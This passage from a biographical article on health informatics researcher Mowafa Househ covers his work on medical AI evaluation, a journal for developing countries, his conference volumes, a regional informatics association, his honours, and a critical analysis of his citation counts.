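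The team also tested whether general-purpose AI could interpret fetal ultrasound images without special training. In a 2026 paper, *Benchmarking Vision LLMs in fetal ultrasound interpretation*, ELsharif, Alzubaidi and colleagues gave nine images to six vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Each model received a standard prompt and questions that experts had written for each image. Three sonographers scored the answers from 1 to 5 on anatomy, potential for measurement, picture quality, whether the fetus looked normal, and clinical recommendations.

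The models read the images poorly with standard prompts and much better with tailored questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached a median score of 19 and ChatGPT-4o 18, presumably out of 25. The models did best on images of the thigh bone and of a cross-section through the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

Nine images are too few to rank models, and the two leading models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The tailored questions may also have helped the models by indicating what to look for, and an expert who can write such questions may not need the answer. The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. The models were strongest on clinical advice and weakest on identifying anatomy and judging image quality, which is dangerous because sensible-sounding advice could make a doctor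 trust a model that has misread the image.

ELsharif and colleagues suggest training models on specialised data. This has some support from another medical task, reading electrocardiograms. *From Anatomy to Pathology*, a November 2026 study of AI and ultrasound, cites a comparison in which a customised model read them better than general-purpose ones.

### His position on medical AI

Househ's clearest public position on medical AI is in a paper he wrote with four others, of whom he was the fourth named. Ali, Qadir and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and Large Language Models in Healthcare*, presented five case studies of ChatGPT at a conference that September:

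- passing the United States medical licensing examination
- identifying ways to prevent cardiovascular disease
- writing discharge reports
- writing clinical vignettes, the short invented cases used in teaching
- writing radiology reports

Househ and his four co-authors expected such tools to reduce doctors' workload, improve diagnosis and give patients information suited to them. They also warned of error, misinformation and bias, and said that developers and health services must deal with these risks before adopting the tools. They called the evidence preliminary. Househ may not have chosen the wording, but the view fits his other work, including the 2020 chatbot review, which also combines enthusiasm for the technology with doubt about the evidence.

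AI has since become much better at diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft AI announced results for a system called MAI-DxO in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system works through a simulated case by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, the system found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

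This makes part of the 2023 warning out of date. Error is no longer a good reason to assume that an AI system will diagnose a difficult written case less accurately than a doctor working alone. The advice about adoption holds up better. The comparison left out teams of specialists, and simulated cases cannot show what happens to patients, so Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, argues more broadly that AI now matches or beats clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, mostly in simulations, but that this does not establish that it is safe or effective in real care. An accuracy score also does not resolve the separate problems of bias and misinformation.

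From June 2021 to June 2024, Househ and Mohammed Ghaly, a specialist in Islamic bioethics at HBKU, were the principal investigators of a project to develop a framework for regulating AI in precision medicine and health technology in Qatar and the Middle East. Househ's profile lists no paper, report or draft framework from the project, and none has turned up elsewhere, so it is unclear whether they finished the framework or any regulator has used it.

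## Editorial work, professional bodies and publication record

Househ has edited a journal and many conference volumes, and he helped start a professional association for the Middle East and North Africa.

### A journal for developing countries

M. Malik, of Brighton and Sussex Medical School, founded the *Journal of Health Informatics in Developing Countries* in early 2007. *The Challenges of Publishing on Health Informatics in Developing Countries*, by the journal's editors Paton, Househ and Malik (2013), explains that the journal was founded because people installing computer systems in poor and overstretched health services had few places to report what they had learned. Submission fees, the need to write in English and the small samples that come with small budgets kept their work out of established journals.

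Malik's journal was at first free to publish in and to read. It relied on volunteers and ran on free software, on a server that Paton provided. The editors first assessed each article themselves and, if it passed, suggested improvements to the authors. The article then went through formal blinded peer review. Reviewers gave extra weight to whether the work would improve health informatics research in the developing world, and the editors accepted that critics might think some papers were too narrow or added too little new knowledge.

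By September 2013 the journal had published 67 articles in 13 issues, and other papers had cited them 91 times. It accepted about 60 per cent of submissions. Eight articles came from Nigeria, more than from any other country, and nine came from New Zealand, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada combined.

Paton and colleagues describe the quality of submissions as low by international standards. The journal applied for indexing in MEDLINE in 2010 but did not meet the requirements, and it applied again in 2013. Paton and colleagues hoped that indexing would bring in better papers, but a journal needs good papers to get indexed. Money was also short. Malik had planned to raise it from universities and international organisations, but in 2012 the journal began charging authors $300 for each accepted paper. Authors in poor countries usually got a reduction or paid nothing, while those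 in better-off places such as Saudi Arabia generally paid.

Househ was one of the editors of the *Journal of Health Informatics in Developing Countries* in 2013, and the Information Resources Management Association's biography from his Riyadh years describes him as its editor-in-chief. No source found gives the year he took that post or the year he left it. The journal continued after 2013. Its page on Scinapse, a database of academic papers, lists 167 publications and 1,257 citations.

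Househ probably holds no journal editorship now. The only outside position on his HBKU profile is the adjunct professorship at Victoria, though such profiles are often incomplete.

### Conference volumes and books

Househ has co-edited at least 11 volumes of conference papers in the IOS Press series Studies in Health Technology and Informatics. The first came from a 2011 conference in Victoria, Information Technology and Communications in Health (ITCH). The other ten came from the International Conference on Informatics, Management and Technology in Healthcare (ICIMTH), which meets every year in Athens. John Mantas and Arie Hasman edited the ICIMTH volume for 2013 on their own, and Househ joined them the next year.

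Papers by Househ and his co-authors appeared in every volume he co-edited. All but one of the counts below come from dblp's *Mowafa Said Househ*, a page in a computer science bibliography. The count for the 2020 volume, which dblp leaves out, comes from Exaly's *Mowafa Said Househ* (2024), a list of his papers and their citations.

| Conference | Title of the volume | Papers with Househ as an author |
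|---|---|---|
| ITCH 2011 | *International Perspectives in Health Informatics* | 5 |
| ICIMTH 2014 | *Integrating Information Technology and Management for Quality of Care* | 15 |
| ICIMTH 2015 | *Enabling Health Informatics Applications* | 11 |
| ICIMTH 2016 | *Unifying the Applications and Foundations of Biomedical and Health Informatics* | 8 |
| ICIMTH 2017 | *Informatics Empowers Healthcare Transformation* | 9 |
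| ICIMTH 2018 | *Data, Informatics and Technology* | 3 |
| ICIMTH 2019 | *Health Informatics Vision* | 4 |
| ICIMTH 2020 | *The Importance of Health Informatics in Public Health during a Pandemic* | 7 |
| ICIMTH 2021 | *Informatics and Technology in Clinical Care and Public Health* | 10 |
| ICIMTH 2022 | *Advances in Informatics, Management and Technology in Healthcare* | 9 |
| ICIMTH 2023 | *Healthcare Transformation with Informatics and Artificial Intelligence* | 12 |

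Of the 120 conference papers that dblp lists for him, 86 are in volumes he co-edited. Most are four pages long, and many are scoping reviews.

The volumes' prefaces mention peer review but give little detail. *Unifying the Applications and Foundations of Biomedical and Health Informatics* (2016) accepted 68 full papers from almost 100 submissions. *Informatics Empowers Healthcare Transformation* (2017) accepted 65 of 97, and *Health Informatics Vision* (2019) accepted 95 of 150. All three prefaces use nearly the same words to thank the reviewers for "thorough and objective refereeing". None explains who handled papers the editors had written.

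Editors of conference proceedings often publish in them, but Househ also published at ICIMTH when he was not an editor. The 2013 volume has six of his papers, and the 2026 volume, which has other editors, has at least two.

Househ also edited two books for Springer with Elizabeth Borycki and Andre Kushniruk, his former supervisor. The first, *Big Data, Big Challenges* (2019), covers the uses and difficulties of very large data sets in health care, including patient safety and ethics. In a 2017 conference paper with two Saudi colleagues, the three had argued that traditional statistics on smaller data sets were in many cases more accurate, and that big data might cause health care more problems than it solved. The second, *Multiple Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, followed in August 2021. Househ contributed to its chapters on mental health chatbots and on AI in the COVID-19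 pandemic.

### The regional association

Countries in the Middle East and North Africa had little presence in the International Medical Informatics Association (IMIA), the world body for the field, and earlier attempts to bring their own organisations together had often failed. The idea of a regional association came up at MEDINFO 2017, a conference in Hangzhou, China. The following April, Al-Shorbaji, Househ and colleagues (2018) made the case for it in *Middle East and North African Health Informatics Association (MENAHIA)*. Najeeb Al-Shorbaji, a retired World Health Organization director, was the first of the paper's 21 authors, and Househ was the second.

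They wanted the association to promote health informatics research and teaching across 22 countries with similar languages, cultures and health problems. It was formed in October 2018 at IMIA's general assembly in Colombo, Sri Lanka. A follow-up with the same main title, *Middle East and North African Health Informatics Association (MENAHIA)* (2019), names Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Morocco as the founding members. Each already had a national association in IMIA. Qatar, where Househ was by then working, was not a founder, but in 2020 he co-wrote a paper about a Health Informatics Association of Qatar.

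The association chose to focus on education, telemedicine and the workforce for its first five years. The 2019 follow-up describes plenty of activity in these areas, but governments and national bodies ran most of it. Morocco's health ministry, for example, planned to bring telemedicine to 160 isolated municipalities by 2025 and had started with six sites. The association endorsed such projects, but it is hard to tell what it added to them.

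Househ contributed to the association most clearly as a writer, co-writing the founding paper and further reports on the association in 2020 and 2022. His research also relates to the workforce aim, since he worked on a list of the skills that Saudi health informatics staff should have and on a 2023 study of digital health careers in the Gulf. It is unclear whether he ever held office in the association.

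### Honours since 2020

In 2020 the International Academy of Health Sciences Informatics elected Househ a fellow. The academy, which dates from 2017 and has IMIA's backing, is an honour society for experts in biomedical and health informatics. His election is the best documented of his later honours because Hamad Bin Khalifa University announced it. The university called him an associate professor in the announcement, so he became a full professor later.

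Househ's HBKU profile lists the other two with few details. One is first place in a 2020 artificial intelligence challenge run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology. The profile does not describe the winning entry or name any teammates.

The other is the 2024 Digital Health Educator Award from the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS) and ZIMAM, a Gulf task force set up in 2016 to develop the digital health workforce. The profile also lists two Canadian awards from before he moved to Riyadh: a trainee award from the Michael Smith Foundation for Health Research in 2003 and a health technology award in northern British Columbia in 2007.

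### How many papers

Profiles of Househ give different numbers of papers, mainly because they date from different years. The university's announcement of his fellowship gives totals of more than 130 papers and at least six books. An undated HIMSS profile gives over 250 papers and 10 books. It lists him as a full professor in Doha but still an adjunct associate professor in Victoria, so it probably dates from before June 2022. His current HBKU profile, which mentions the 2024 award, gives over 350 papers and more than 14 books. The 11 conference volumes and two Springer books make up most of those books.

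Databases find fewer papers than he does, perhaps because they miss some chapters and short conference pieces. They disagree much more about citations.

| Database | Date of figures | Papers | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaly | February 2024 | 182 | 7,824 | 32 |
| TopSciNet | 2024 | No total | 31,339 | 52 |
| Scinapse | Undated | 212 | About 47,600 | 57 |
| Rankless | 2026 | 235 | About 4,800 | None given |

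The h-index combines output and citations: a researcher with an h-index of 52 has 52 papers with at least 52 citations each.

Scinapse has the highest total, but only 2,721 of its citations, or about 6 per cent, are to the 90 papers that Househ led. TopSciNet's *Househ, Mowafa* attributes 2,410 citations, or about 8 per cent, to the 167 papers on which he was the only, first or last author. In health research the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the senior researcher. TopSciNet does not name its source, but its measures match those of a well-known Stanford University ranking that uses the Scopus database. If that ranking is its source, TopSciNet is the best available check on the Scinapse figures, and its 8 per cent supports Scinapse's 6 per cent.

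### Papers with very many authors

Most of the gap comes from a small number of papers by very large groups. The Global Burden of Disease is an international project that estimates how many people die or fall ill from each cause in each country. Other researchers cite its results very often, because almost all papers about a disease open with how common it is.

Exaly's list includes at least 13 papers from the project or from related work that maps disease and child deaths. Together they have 3,956 citations, just over half of his total at the time. One of them, a 2019 paper on 29 groups of cancers, has 1,691. The most cited paper from his own circle of collaborators, the 2020 study of COVID-19 tweets, has 561.

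Citation databases normally give every author full credit for every citation. If 100 people write a paper and 1,000 later papers cite it, each author's total rises by 1,000. Someone who joins a dozen such papers can gain thousands of citations from a modest amount of work on each.

The order of names doesn't show who did what. A 2021 paper on the quality of cause-of-death data has about 90 authors, most of them listed alphabetically, with Househ between Holla and Ibitoye. Collaborators on this kind of project often supply data, check estimates for a country they know or comment on drafts. It is not clear what Househ did on each paper, though there is nothing improper in his being listed. Citations of these papers are a poor measure of his own influence.

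One way to correct for this is to divide the credit for each paper among its authors. TopSciNet's hm-index does this, and it lowers Househ's score from 52 to 16.

The gap is also recent. In TopSciNet's yearly figures, his total citations grew more than eightfold in three years, while citations to papers on which he was the sole, first or last author slightly more than doubled.

| Up to | All citations | Citations to papers he wrote alone, first or last | Share |
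|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,746 | 1,032 | 28% |
| 2022 | 6,210 | 1,220 | 20% |
| 2023 | 16,568 | 1,731 | 10% |
| 2024 | 31,339 | 2,410 | 8% |

Rankless has probably left out the Global Burden of Disease consortium papers, which would help explain why its total is low despite the evidence above. The site chooses top collaborators by the citations to their joint papers, and those it lists for Househ are regular co-authors such as Abd-alrazaq and Shah, with nobody from the consortium's leadership. It also counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited. Its data come from OpenAlex, an open research database that can match papers to the wrong author, according to a warning on the site.

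If so, its total of 4,800 is the most useful of the four. It is close to Exaly's total without the 13 large papers, which was 3,868 in early 2024 and will have grown since. Work by Househ and his own collaborators has therefore probably been cited about 5,000 times or somewhat more. Scinapse's count of 2,721 citations to papers he led is too low an estimate because it leaves out studies like the one on COVID-19 tweets, where he worked with a small team but was neither first nor last author.
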